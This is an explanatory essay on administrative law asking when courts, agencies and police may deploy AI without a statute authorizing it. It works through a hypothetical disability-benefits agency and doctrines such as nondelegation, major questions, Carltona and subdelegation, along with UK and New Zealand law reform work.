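# When public bodies may deploy AI without a law authorizing it

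## The question and what counts as legislative authorization

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to read documents, sort cases, recognise faces and, in some places, decide what a person owes or receives. The powers of government come from law, and in a democracy the chief source of law is an elected legislature. But courts, agencies, police forces and armed forces mostly approve their own use of AI through committees, officials and internal guidance, without a vote in the legislature. Lawyers disagree about how far public bodies may do this. The disagreement concerns old doctrines about delegated power, which judges developed with human officials in mind, and a much smaller body of statute on automation.

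### Four uses in one agency

Suppose an agency pays a disability benefit. An Act defines in general terms who qualifies, gives a minister the power to decide claims, and leaves the detail to regulations and guidance. The agency's managers are considering four uses of AI.

- **Use A.** A language model summarises each claimant's file (medical letters, old decisions, correspondence) for the official who will decide the claim.
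- **Use B.** A model scores claims for the risk of fraud and ranks them, and investigators work down from the top.
- **Use C.** A system decides claims and sends out the payment or the refusal. No official looks at the case.
- **Use D.** A language model rewrites the guidance that fixes who qualifies, for instance how short a distance a claimant must be able to walk to count as severely disabled, and the agency adopts the new text.

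The agency might buy all four from one supplier and run them on the same model, but they affect the claimant very differently. Summaries change what an official reads, a ranking changes who is investigated, use C decides a person's legal entitlement, and use D changes the rule for everyone at once.

A deployment decision is a decision to use an AI system for a given public task on given terms. It combines three choices that people often argue about as if they were one. The first is whether AI should do the task at all, which is a question about how the state treats people, such as whether a machine may refuse a disabled person money. The second is which system to use, which is largely a technical and commercial matter of error rates, price and security, and the answer may change within months. The third is the terms of use. In use B, these include the score at which an investigation starts,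 whether the investigator sees the score, whether the claimant can find out about it, and whether payments continue during the investigation. If the agency automatically suspends payment for the highest-scoring claims, it has automated a decision, though its managers still describe the system as a ranking tool.

People who insist that the legislature must decide usually have in mind the first of these choices or the more serious terms, while those who reply that no legislature could keep up are usually thinking of the choice of system, so they can both be right.

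### Decision support and full automation

Uses A and B are decision support, in which the system provides information on cases or sorts them, and an official then decides them. Use C produces fully automated decisions, which take effect in individual cases without an official considering the case. Use D is neither, because it involves no decision on an individual case.

UK data protection law treats decision support and full automation differently. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq 2026) explains that, since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. The person affected has a right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved,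 even if the AI materially influenced the outcome. An agency can therefore avoid the requirements by putting an official back into the process, provided that the official's involvement is meaningful. An official who clears a queue of recommendations by clicking is closer to use C than one who opens the file and sometimes disagrees with the recommendation.

Huq looks to the common law to fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information that a decision requires. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must therefore inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. The duty is currently undemanding, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, who wrote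 a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks courts can adapt the existing test. On either view, the duty concerns how well an official uses a tool and leaves open who had to permit it. Article 22C leaves the same question open, since it regulates automated decisions without giving any department the power to make them.

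### The chain of authority

Voters elect a legislature, which passes an Act giving a power to a minister or an agency. The head of the agency assigns the work to officials, under delegation rules that differ by country, and an official may then use an AI system. The official answers to the agency, the agency or its minister answers to the legislature, and the legislature answers to the voters. Nobody can hold the software itself to account in this way, because it can't be questioned in committee or dismissed.

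Courts have so far refused to exempt automated errors from judicial review. *Automation under review*, a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson, describes *Yorston v Attorney General*, a 2026 decision of New Zealand's Court of Appeal. An automated system had produced an inaccurate criminal conviction history for a person, and the court rejected the argument that the errors were beyond judicial review because a machine had made them. It treated retrieving the history as an exercise of executive power like any other. But the ruling concerns who is responsible for mistakes, and a body can be responsible for a decision that it had no power to automate.

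An internal body is a committee, board or official inside an institution that approves the institution's use of AI without a vote of the legislature. Examples are a department's AI governance board, a court's technology committee and a police force's chief data officer. However expert and careful its members are, an internal body has only the authority the institution can give it. It can choose among the things the legislature has empowered the institution to do, but it cannot add to them.

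### Forms of authorization, from strongest to weakest

Legislative authorization means permission in a statute that either names AI or grants a power broad enough to cover it. The table ranks what people offer as evidence of authorization, according to how directly the legislature considered the use of AI before it began.

| Form | What the legislature has done | Does it authorize the use? |
|---|---|---|
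| Statute that names automation | Provided in terms that a computer may make certain decisions | Yes, for those decisions |
| Framework statute | Permitted a class of AI uses on conditions and left single deployments to others | Yes, while the agency meets the conditions |
| General power | Given the agency a function without mentioning machines | Yes, if the power is wide enough on its proper reading |
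| Budget line | Voted money for a programme or a system | Seldom |
| Later ratification | Approved the use after it had started | From then on, and for the past only if the new law reaches back |
| Silence | Nothing | No |

Benefits law has good examples of the strongest form. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, allows a decision that falls to the Secretary of State under the listed benefits legislation to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section also covers the computers of contractors who may make such decisions themselves. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is similar. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits there, lists it under the heading "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions".

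Section 2 clearly allows a computer to make decisions, but apart from requiring a responsible officer, it leaves the department to choose which computer to use and on what terms. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that Parliament passed the Act long before large language models came into general use, and that the section presumes human responsibility for the machine's operation. That presumption easily fits a program that applies fixed rates to a claimant's income, but it is harder to know what an officer's responsibility for "operation" means when a model has learned its own patterns from old cases.

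Section 2 also supports two opposing arguments about decisions outside the benefits it covers. If Parliament thought express words necessary in 1998, a statute without them may not allow a computer to decide. Or perhaps the drafters only wanted to remove a doubt, and an ordinary power to decide claims would have been enough. The same dispute arises wherever a legislature has mentioned automation in one Act and left it out of the next, and it is the main difficulty with relying on a general power. Someone must interpret that power to include automated decisions, and the agency's own lawyer is usually the first to do so.

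Legislative funding for an activity is weaker evidence of authorization than it may seem. According to a submission to a committee of the UK Parliament, the Public Accounts Committee was already worried in 1932 about heavy spending without express parliamentary authority. The Acts that release public money describe broad groups of activity, so a reader may struggle to trace spending to a particular new function. A member who votes for "benefit administration" has not considered use C. American law is even stricter about inferring consent from funding. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government argued that Congress had ratified the detention of Japanese Americans by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Supreme Court replied that an appropriation must plainly show a purpose to grant the precise authority in question.

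Later ratification ranks low because of when it happens. A ratifying statute can be as explicit as any other and has the same effect once it is in force. But by the time legislators vote on it, the agency has paid for the system and used it to decide thousands of claims, so legislators who vote no must also decide what happens to those claims.

### Why buying software is easy

Governments nonetheless acquire software every day without a statute that mentions it, mostly lawfully. The usual explanation in the UK goes back to a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative drafter. Ram advised that a minister, unlike a body created by statute, may exercise any power of the Crown unless a statute prevents it, so for a government department "one must look at the statutes to see what it may ...". The Treasury later turned this advice into the so-called Ram doctrine,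 which holds that ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits them.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's 2013 report, *The pre-emption of Parliament*, concluded that the phrase "Ram doctrine" was inaccurate and that officials should stop using it. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, told the committee that Ram had never stated the doctrine attributed to him. Sedley found Ram's actual proposition, that government may do what is reasonably ancillary to its functions, unobjectionable. Judicial review, human rights law, the existing rights of private persons and rules on public money all constrain ministers in ways they do not constrain private individuals.

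The courts have been more generous to ministers than the committee was, though with misgivings. In *ex parte C* the Court of Appeal considered a list that the Health Secretary kept, without statutory authority, of people unsuitable to work with children. Lady Justice Hale reasoned that a private person could lawfully keep such a list, so the minister could too, and that keeping it did not of itself interfere with anyone's rights. In the *Shrewsbury* case of 2008 Lord Justice Carnwath felt bound by that ruling but doubted it. He observed that every function of government requires powers to make contracts and convey property, and that these powers do not show what further functions a minister may take on without statute. Lord Justice Richards, in the same case, expressly declined to endorse those remarks, so the extent of the power remains unsettled. A minister told the House of Lords in 2003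 that the government had no list of occasions on which ministers had chosen to act at common law instead of legislating (Hansard 2003).

American departments are in a similar position, but on a different legal basis. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Tingey* (1831) that the federal government can make contracts incidental to its powers, and Congress has since passed detailed procurement laws. Section 301 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the head of a department make regulations for "the distribution and performance of its business" and for its records, which easily covers an internal policy on AI. But in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court described section 301 as a "housekeeping statute" for rules of organization, procedure or practice. It refused to treat the section as authority for substantive rules, which in that case governed the disclosure of information that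 contractors had given the government.

So the power to buy a system does not include the power to decide cases with it. A software contract binds the agency and the supplier, but refusing a benefit changes the position of a third person, and the agency can refuse only because a statute gives it that power. The Attorney General of the day told the Lords committee that where a statutory power covers an area, the Crown cannot rely on its common law powers in that area instead. A valid contract for use C shows that the agency lawfully owns the software, but the agency must still find its authority to let the software refuse claims in the benefits statute.

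### How to read silence

Most statutes that confer powers on officials contain nothing about AI. The best-known method for interpreting that sort of gap comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and no statute authorized the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against the President. In a concurring opinion Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential action into three categories:

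1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the inertia or indifference of Congress may in practice leave room for the President to act.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and can rely only on whatever constitutional power Congress is unable to take away.

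Jackson put the steel seizure in category 3 even though no Act expressly forbade it. Congress had passed three statutes on the seizure of property, the President had followed none of them, and Jackson took the subject to be one that Congress had already dealt with. By the same reasoning, a benefits statute that never mentions machines may still address use C. If it requires an officer to interview the claimant and weigh the medical evidence, the legislature has set out a procedure, and a system that skips it conflicts with the Act.

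A long practice that Congress knew about and tolerated can support a finding of authorization. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a President's settlement of claims against Iran partly on that ground. The argument is of little use to an agency that has kept quiet about its AI system, because legislators cannot acquiesce in a practice they don't know about.

Jackson's scheme carries over only in part. A President has some powers directly from the Constitution, and so may be able to act in the twilight zone, where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority. A federal agency has only the powers Congress confers and cannot act without them, so the question for an agency is how broad its general power is. A British minister falls somewhere in between, with common law capacities to buy and organise but not to refuse a statutory benefit.

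### Two law reform bodies take up the question

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, named automated decisions in the public sector as one of ten new projects in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). The programme states that the UK has no specific legal framework for these decisions, and that whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system "to discharge a particular statutory function" remains unanswered. It describes building such a framework as arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. Section 2 of the 1998 Act answers the question for some benefits, but the general position is unsettled.

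The commissioners first suggested the topic in a consultation in March 2021, paused the whole programme in February 2023, and resumed it after the general election of July 2024. The project is to begin with a scoping phase that identifies important systems across government and the legal barriers they face, before the commissioners consider general solutions and particular departments. It might produce an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for each department, or a guide to best practice.

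It is hard to establish how much of this has happened. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project as one of 20 that the commission was delivering in April 2026. But its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), published in June, omits the project from the table of public law projects, and the targets for the year to March 2027 include neither a report nor a consultation paper on it. Staff have discussed the subject at a roundtable with officials, academics and judges. This is consistent with early scoping but not with later stages of work.

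New Zealand started later and has a firmer timetable. *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), an announcement of 21 April, records that the Minister of Justice had asked for a review. The country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject. The New Zealand Law Commission's terms of reference include the central question of whether, and in what circumstances, government needs or should have legislative authority for automated decisions, and how a legislature should give that authority under both new and existing powers. The commission will consider both full automation and decision support, including scores and triage, without assuming that the same rules should apply to each. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028.

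The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed for a quicker answer in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asking for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee is concerned with harm to rights from AI in both business and government, which is a wider question than who may authorize a public body's system. The New Zealand commissioners will not advise on whether any particular use is lawful. An agency considering uses A to D would have to wait for ministers to decide whether to accept the commissioners' eventual recommendations, and then apply them itself.

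## Choices the legislature must make itself

An agency that acts before the law is reformed has to work within the doctrines courts already apply. American courts have two doctrines about what Congress must decide for itself. The nondelegation doctrine bars a legislature from giving away its power to make law. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Critics of government AI appeal to both, although judges developed neither with an agency's tools in mind.

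### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, but Congress may leave choices to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. A literal reading might forbid leaving them any real choice, and no modern government could run that way. The Supreme Court applied the "intelligible principle" test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), upholding a law that told the President to investigate what goods cost to make at home and abroad and to set import duties that equalized those costs. Under later cases, Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the power it delegates.

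The test is easy to pass. As the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes, the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Both cases involved the New Deal's National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Act let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no guidance on when to do so. In *Schechter Poultry*, it let him approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted for whole industries, with almost no standard for approving them.

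A revival seemed possible after *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and left the Attorney General to specify how this applied to roughly half a million people convicted before the Act. Four justices upheld the arrangement by reading the Act narrowly, as requiring him to register those people as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but was willing to reconsider the Court's approach in another case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, proposed a stricter test, under which Congress must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. The executive could then fill in details or find the facts on which a rule's application depends, and Congress could also give it tasks that are not legislative.

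An agency that decides disability claims would mostly pass Gorsuch's test, because whether a claimant can walk fifty metres is a question of fact. Use D, in which a language model rewrites the guidance on who qualifies, would be more likely to fail, because choosing between a twenty-metre and a fifty-metre threshold looks like policy. The risk would be the same if a civil servant wrote the guidance.

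In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court did not revive strict limits on Congress's power to delegate. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every carrier of interstate telecommunications must contribute. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' total projected revenue, and each carrier pays that fraction of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit organization, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical limit on it.

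The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on the statutory requirement that contributions be "sufficient" to support the subsidies. The FCC must collect what the programmes need and no more. This ceiling limits the FCC somewhat because Congress also specified what the money is for. The FCC may subsidize only services that are affordable, that a substantial majority of households already buy, and that are essential to education, health or safety. The majority thought requiring a numerical cap would be a poor safeguard, because a statute with an enormous cap would pass while one with tight verbal limits but no number would fail.

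Most benefits statutes would easily meet this standard. Even a general definition of disability supplies a policy and some boundaries, and the Court has in the past upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices.

### The private administrator

A private nonprofit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, helps the FCC with the arithmetic by projecting the fund's expenses and adding up the carriers' revenue estimates. The challengers also objected to this arrangement, under the legal doctrine that limits what government may delegate to private parties.

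The branch grew out of two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let the largest producers and their workers set hours and wages that bound smaller competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which boards of producers only proposed prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. *Consumers' Research* treated the FCC's administrator, a private company, as permissible like the boards in *Adkins*. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before publishing the charge. The published charge counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days.

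The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Court answered that the agency need only give its "say-so, regardless of how freely given". AI suppliers can easily meet this standard. If a contractor runs the fraud model in use B and sends the agency a ranked list, the arrangement would probably survive a challenge as long as an official must approve each investigation, even if the official approves everything. British data protection law is stricter because it tests for meaningful human involvement.

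The law is less settled when the private party's decision takes effect before the agency reviews it. Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether later review is enough in the case of a private authority that polices doping and safety in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit held that the Federal Trade Commission's power to reverse a penalty afterwards was not enough, because penalties take effect at once unless someone grants a stay. The Sixth Circuit found the review sufficient, at least where a challenger attacks the whole statute and not a particular penalty. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a contractor ran use C and its refusals took effect immediately, with an appeal to the agency only later, it would resemble the horse racing authority and could face the same objection.

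These cases concern private people and companies with their own interests. An agency that runs the software itself has not given power to a private party. It may still be subject to the separate rule on subdelegation, which limits how far the holder of a statutory power may pass it on.

### Too much power, or no power

The nondelegation doctrine addresses only the complaint that Congress gave an agency too much power. Most disputes over AI deployments are about whether Congress gave the agency the power at all, though people often confuse the two complaints in public arguments about AI and delegation.

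In use C, an American court would find an intelligible principle in an Act like the disability one without much trouble, but that would establish only that the Act is valid. The court could uphold all of it and still find that the agency had exceeded the Act's terms by letting software refuse claims.

The remedies also differ. If a statute gives away too much, Congress has to make some of the policy choice itself, because redrafting the same grant will not fix the problem. If a statute doesn't cover what the agency did, Congress can pass one that does. Legislators who want use C could enact something like section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998. If an agency or police force can't point to any statute, there is no grant of power for a court to find excessive.

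So reviving nondelegation along the lines of Gorsuch's dissent would restrain government AI less than its supporters might hope. It would narrow what agencies can do, with or without AI, but would not settle whether a statute that uses the word "officer" allows a machine to fill that role.

### Major questions after the tariff case

The major questions doctrine does concern coverage, which makes it the more promising of the two for a challenger. Its leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used its statutory power to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to move electricity generation across the country away from coal. The dictionary definition of those words might have covered this, but the Court doubted that Congress would have settled such a large matter in such vague language. An agency must point to clear authorization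 from Congress when it claims a power that is extraordinary, judging by its breadth, its novelty and its economic and political significance.

The justices returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute allows the President, in an emergency, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump had relied on those words to impose tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner. Six justices held that the statute did not authorize tariffs, but they disagreed about why:

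- Chief Justice John Roberts, with Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine. No President had used the statute for tariffs in half a century, and the sums at stake dwarfed those in earlier cases.
- Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the provision, which combine into 99 powers, and observed that none of the other 98 raises revenue.
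- Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas. They would have kept the doctrine out of foreign affairs.

The justices who applied the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress. He reasons that officials have every incentive to find new powers in old statutes, and that once a court agrees with them, a President can veto any bill to take the power back. Barrett treats it as ordinary reading in context. In her view, a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, but context can show that Congress has delegated one even if it never said so expressly. She is wary of judges who demand more clarity than the best reading of a text requires.

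The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the major questions doctrine now appears more tenuous. That may be too strong for domestic agencies, because the three dissenters had joined earlier major questions decisions and their objection in the tariff case was about foreign affairs. An agency that automates disability claims could still face six justices who accept some version of the doctrine. The armed forces face less legal risk, since Kavanaugh would also relax the nondelegation doctrine in national security cases.

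### Is a large AI deployment a major question?

The argument that it is runs roughly as follows.

1. A national deployment of AI has vast economic and political significance.
2. The power to deploy it is new.
3. The statute on which the agency relies is vague about that power.
4. A decision to use AI is the sort of power that the doctrine covers.
5. The agency must therefore show clear authorization from Congress.

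The economic significance of use C is hard to measure. In the decided cases, judges counted the change the government was making, such as the $430 billion of student debt the Education Department tried to cancel in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A disability programme may pay out sums of that order, but if use C works as intended, it pays the same people the same amounts as before. The relevant figure is the difference the system makes, which is meant to be small but could be large if the system goes wrong. Political significance is easier to show, because many people object to a machine refusing a disabled person money, whatever the sums involved. The Court has counted *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a dispute over assisted suicide, among its major questions cases, so the stakes need not be mainly financial.

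A language model's novelty probably does little by itself to show that an agency is claiming new authority. Every tool is new when an agency first buys it, and the justices have given weight to a lack of precedent when the authority claimed was also very broad. An agency that has decided disability claims for decades can say that it claims no new authority by deciding them with software. A challenger would reply that a refusal no official has considered is a new kind of government act, an argument that has some force for use C but very little for use A.

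The statutory text often won't fit the argument either. In the tariff case, the parties disputed whether the word "regulate" included a particular power. A benefits Act usually grants the power to decide claims in plain terms but doesn't specify the means. If the Act sets out a procedure that the software skips, the challenger can rely on the ordinary meaning of the words and doesn't need a special doctrine.

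The fourth premise is the weakest. Cancelling debts, closing coal plants, requiring vaccination and taxing imports all exercise power over the public. None of the cases Roberts discussed was about how an agency organized its own work. If the doctrine reached internal methods, agencies might have needed clear authorization to replace paper files with databases, which would be hard to reconcile with departments' general statutory power to arrange their own business.

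The objection has limits, though. An agency can't rely on the argument that it hands out benefits and coerces nobody, because *Nebraska* also concerned a benefit, relief for borrowers. Some of the old cases that Gorsuch collected in *Learning Resources* are about means. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owners' credit to keep it running. The court held that his power to manage the mine did not include borrowing, even in an emergency, because borrowing was not part of the usual way of running a mine. The manager was doing the authorized job by a method that exposed the owners to something they had not agreed to. A court could say the same of an agency that let software refuse claims, if the change exposed claimants to a new risk or took away a hearing that Congress had assumed they would get.

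An agency's method therefore becomes a question of power over the public when it changes what happens to people. Use A is internal on any view. Use B is mostly internal until the agency automatically suspends payments for the highest scores. Use C is borderline, and use D is an exercise of power over the public. Against uses C and D, a challenger would probably do better with Kagan's approach than with the doctrine itself, by arguing that the Act, read as a whole and in light of how Congress usually delegates, does not cover what the agency has done. That argument could appeal to all nine justices, and the challenger would not have to prove that a software purchase is extraordinary.

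The doctrine also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't limit a city police force. Under the German essentiality doctrine, the legislature must itself decide what is essential to fundamental rights. That doctrine starts from the effect on the person, so it applies more easily when little money is at stake.

### Do people still set the objective?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the best-known defence of machine learning under these doctrines in 2017. They distinguished uses that support an official's judgment from uses that determine the outcome. They saw little legal difficulty in the supporting uses, or in using machine learning for choices the law already leaves to an agency's discretion, such as where to send inspectors. If an agency may pick inspection sites at random, it may surely pick them with a model. They found more difficulty with "adjudicating by algorithm"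 and "rulemaking by robot", which correspond to uses C and D.

Even there, they thought the nondelegation doctrine was no obstacle. The kind of machine-learning algorithm they had in mind cannot choose its own goal, so someone must give it a mathematical objective. For example, the objective might be to forecast pipeline accidents with as little error as possible, counting a missed accident ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The algorithm then finds the combination of variables that best meets that objective. Congress still sets the policy, and officials translate it into the objective. Since the law requires only an intelligible principle, an objective precise enough for a computer should more than satisfy it. An algorithm also lacks the business interests that made the delegation in *Carter Coal* objectionable.

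Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers University, was more doubtful in a 2021 essay. He argued that opaque models, which rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense, fit badly with some basic commitments of administrative law. Agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, their rules should connect means to ends, and outsiders should be able to review what they do. Giving a model a precise objective does not ensure any of this. An agency can state exactly what its fraud model minimizes and still be unable to tell a claimant why the model ranked that claim near the top. Coglianese answers that an official who fines a company for storing food too warm need not explain how a thermometer works, only that it is accurate. The comparison works for pipeline leaks, which either happen or don't, but less well for deciding who is "severely disabled", because people disagree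 about what an accurate answer would be.

The premise about objectives is also dated, because it describes a model that an agency trains for one task. An agency that uses a general-purpose language model, or an agent built on one, usually writes instructions in ordinary language, such as "read this file and decide whether the claimant meets the statutory test." The company that trained the model chose its mathematical objective for purposes unrelated to disability benefits. The agency's instruction may be no more precise than the Act, and the system has to interpret it, much as a new official would. In doing so, it may settle points that neither the Act nor the guidance addresses, such as how to treat a claimant who can walk fifty metres on some days but not on others.

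This does not make the deployment a nondelegation violation. The intelligible principle binds the agency whatever tool it uses, and officials have always worked from broad instructions. But Coglianese and Lehr's argument no longer supports that conclusion, because a general-purpose agent does not force the government to state its goals more exactly than the law requires. Some of the policy may now depend on how the model interprets its instructions, which no official chose and which may change when the supplier issues a new version. For use D, the argument was never complete, since Coglianese and Lehr accepted that most rules involve value judgments that prediction cannot supply.

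### Authorization from bodies other than Congress

On a more radical view, procedure and good design cannot make up for missing consent. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, start from the premise that using a system to allocate welfare or determine legal status is an act of rule. They draw on early modern Protestant political thought, in which rulers held office under a covenant with the people and lost their claim to obedience if they broke it. They conclude that the people subject to algorithmic power must authorize it through bodies that represent them.

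Those bodies need not be legislatures. Unions would bargain over AI that assigns shifts or tracks productivity. Tribal governments would accept or refuse systems within their own affairs, and tenant councils would have a say, and in some cases a veto, over software that screens tenants or allocates repairs. Existing law partly supports this. Federal regulations, for example, already require housing providers to give reasonable consideration to the concerns of tenant organizations. But a right to consideration is much weaker than a veto, and Mei and Broyde acknowledge that the labour and religious freedom cases they cite are not about AI.

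Mei and Broyde explain why consent matters more persuasively than they explain who should give it. If Congress voted on use C, it would represent claimants only as a small part of a national electorate, and a claimants' council might well know more about what goes wrong when software reads medical letters. But if the council could block the system, the agency would have given a private group final authority over a public programme, which *Carter Coal* and its successors forbid. Mei and Broyde raise this problem but don't resolve it. Under current doctrine, an agency could let such a council advise on the system or object to it, so long as the agency made the final decision.

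## Handing a decision to a subordinate, an outsider or a machine

A statute gives power to a particular person or body, such as "the Secretary of State", "the Commission" or "an officer", who rarely does all the work. Courts have long decided who else may do it, and their rules on subdelegation concern people and organisations. An agency that wants software to decide claims has little guidance beyond these rules unless its statute mentions computers.

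### Subordinates and outsiders in American law

The leading American case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local phone companies to share parts of their networks with new rivals. When choosing which parts, the FCC had to consider whether lack of access would "impair" a rival's service. Courts rejected the FCC's first two attempts to define impairment, the second partly because it ignored differences between local markets. In 2003 the FCC therefore made a provisional national finding about the switches that serve homes and small businesses, and let each state's regulatory commission override it locally.

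The court struck down this arrangement in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams. When Congress gives an agency a power without mentioning subdelegation, courts presume that the agency's own subordinates may exercise it, but they don't presume the same for outsiders, even public ones like a state commission.

In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Matthew Stephenson, who worked on the opinion as Williams's clerk, draws from it two reasons to treat outsiders differently from subordinates. First, when a subordinate decides, everyone knows the agency is responsible, but an outside decision-maker blurs that responsibility, which an agency under pressure from lobbyists may welcome. Second, outsiders may lack the agency's national outlook and pursue goals of their own, which Williams called policy drift.

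Outsiders may still contribute if the agency keeps the decision. An agency can make its approval depend on an outsider's consent if that condition is reasonable, for example by granting rights of way over federal land only where neighbouring local governments agree. It can also rely on outsiders for advice and for facts, including facts that settle the case. But it may not "rubber stamp" what they have decided. Stephenson infers that the FCC could have made its scheme lawful by asking the state commissions for recommendations and issuing the decisions itself, even if it accepted nearly every recommendation.

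Stephenson admires the opinion but doubts that its categories are as clear as they look. In *Tabor* (1977), the same court had let a federal board certify actuaries who had passed a private society's exam, although the board neither designed nor reviewed that exam. In *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), the Supreme Court let states help decide who counted as unemployed under a federal programme. Small differences in statutory wording might explain both cases, but if so much depends on wording, the categories give agencies less guidance. Williams also left it unclear when relying on an outsider's facts amounts to handing over the decision.

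He also gave no weight to expertise, and his opinion doesn't address the FCC's argument that state commissions knew their own markets better. Stephenson thinks it may be worth losing some accuracy to stop agencies from outsourcing hard choices. An agency that defends its software as more accurate than its staff is making much the same argument as the FCC, and under this opinion accuracy would not give the agency the authority it lacks.

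### The official as the minister

In British law, responsible officials may exercise a minister's functions under the minister's authority, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. The Court of Appeal applied this principle in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A civil servant had made an order requisitioning Carltona's factory for the Commissioners during the Second World War, and the court upheld it. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

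Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision is in law the minister's decision, so strictly no power is delegated. A delegate, by contrast, receives a power from its holder, who must keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably the holder's own. Illingworth writes in *Medieval institutions* that the responsible minister acts through the official, so the usual limits on delegation do not apply.

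Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, describes how far the courts have extended the principle. It covers staff of executive agencies, such as the former Benefits Agency, because a minister remains accountable for them, but not holders of independent statutory offices. In *Bourgass* (2015) the Supreme Court held that prison governors could not exercise the Secretary of State's power to keep a prisoner in segregation beyond 72 hours. The requirement for the Secretary of State's approval existed as a check on the prison, and letting a governor give that approval would have defeated its purpose. Where officials may exercise a power, courts let the department choose which official does so unless its choice is irrational.

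Canadian courts presume that a person given a discretionary power by statute must exercise it personally, though the wording or purpose of the Act can rebut the presumption. In *R. v. Harrison*, decided in the 1970s, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a power given to a minister often implies that officials may use it. Paul Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, suggests that worry about subdelegation explains why Canadian and British legislatures have sometimes expressly allowed computers to make decisions.

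### Adams and the limits of Carltona

In July 1973 a junior minister ordered the internment without trial of Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, in Northern Ireland. Courts later convicted Adams of escape offences. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* (2020) recounts that government papers made public decades later revealed official doubts about whether the detention had been lawful. In *R v Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions. It held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally, and he had never done so.

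The judgment rested mainly on the text of the legislation, which gave the Secretary of State the power to make a custody order but let junior ministers sign one. Lord Kerr thought this deliberately separated deciding from signing. He also noted that a later Secretary of State had considered every such order personally, so the workload had not made delegation inevitable. The seriousness of detention without trial supported his reading. Butler doubts that seriousness alone would have been enough, because the court also approved an earlier case in which a suspect's detention had continued without the Secretary of State personally deciding it.

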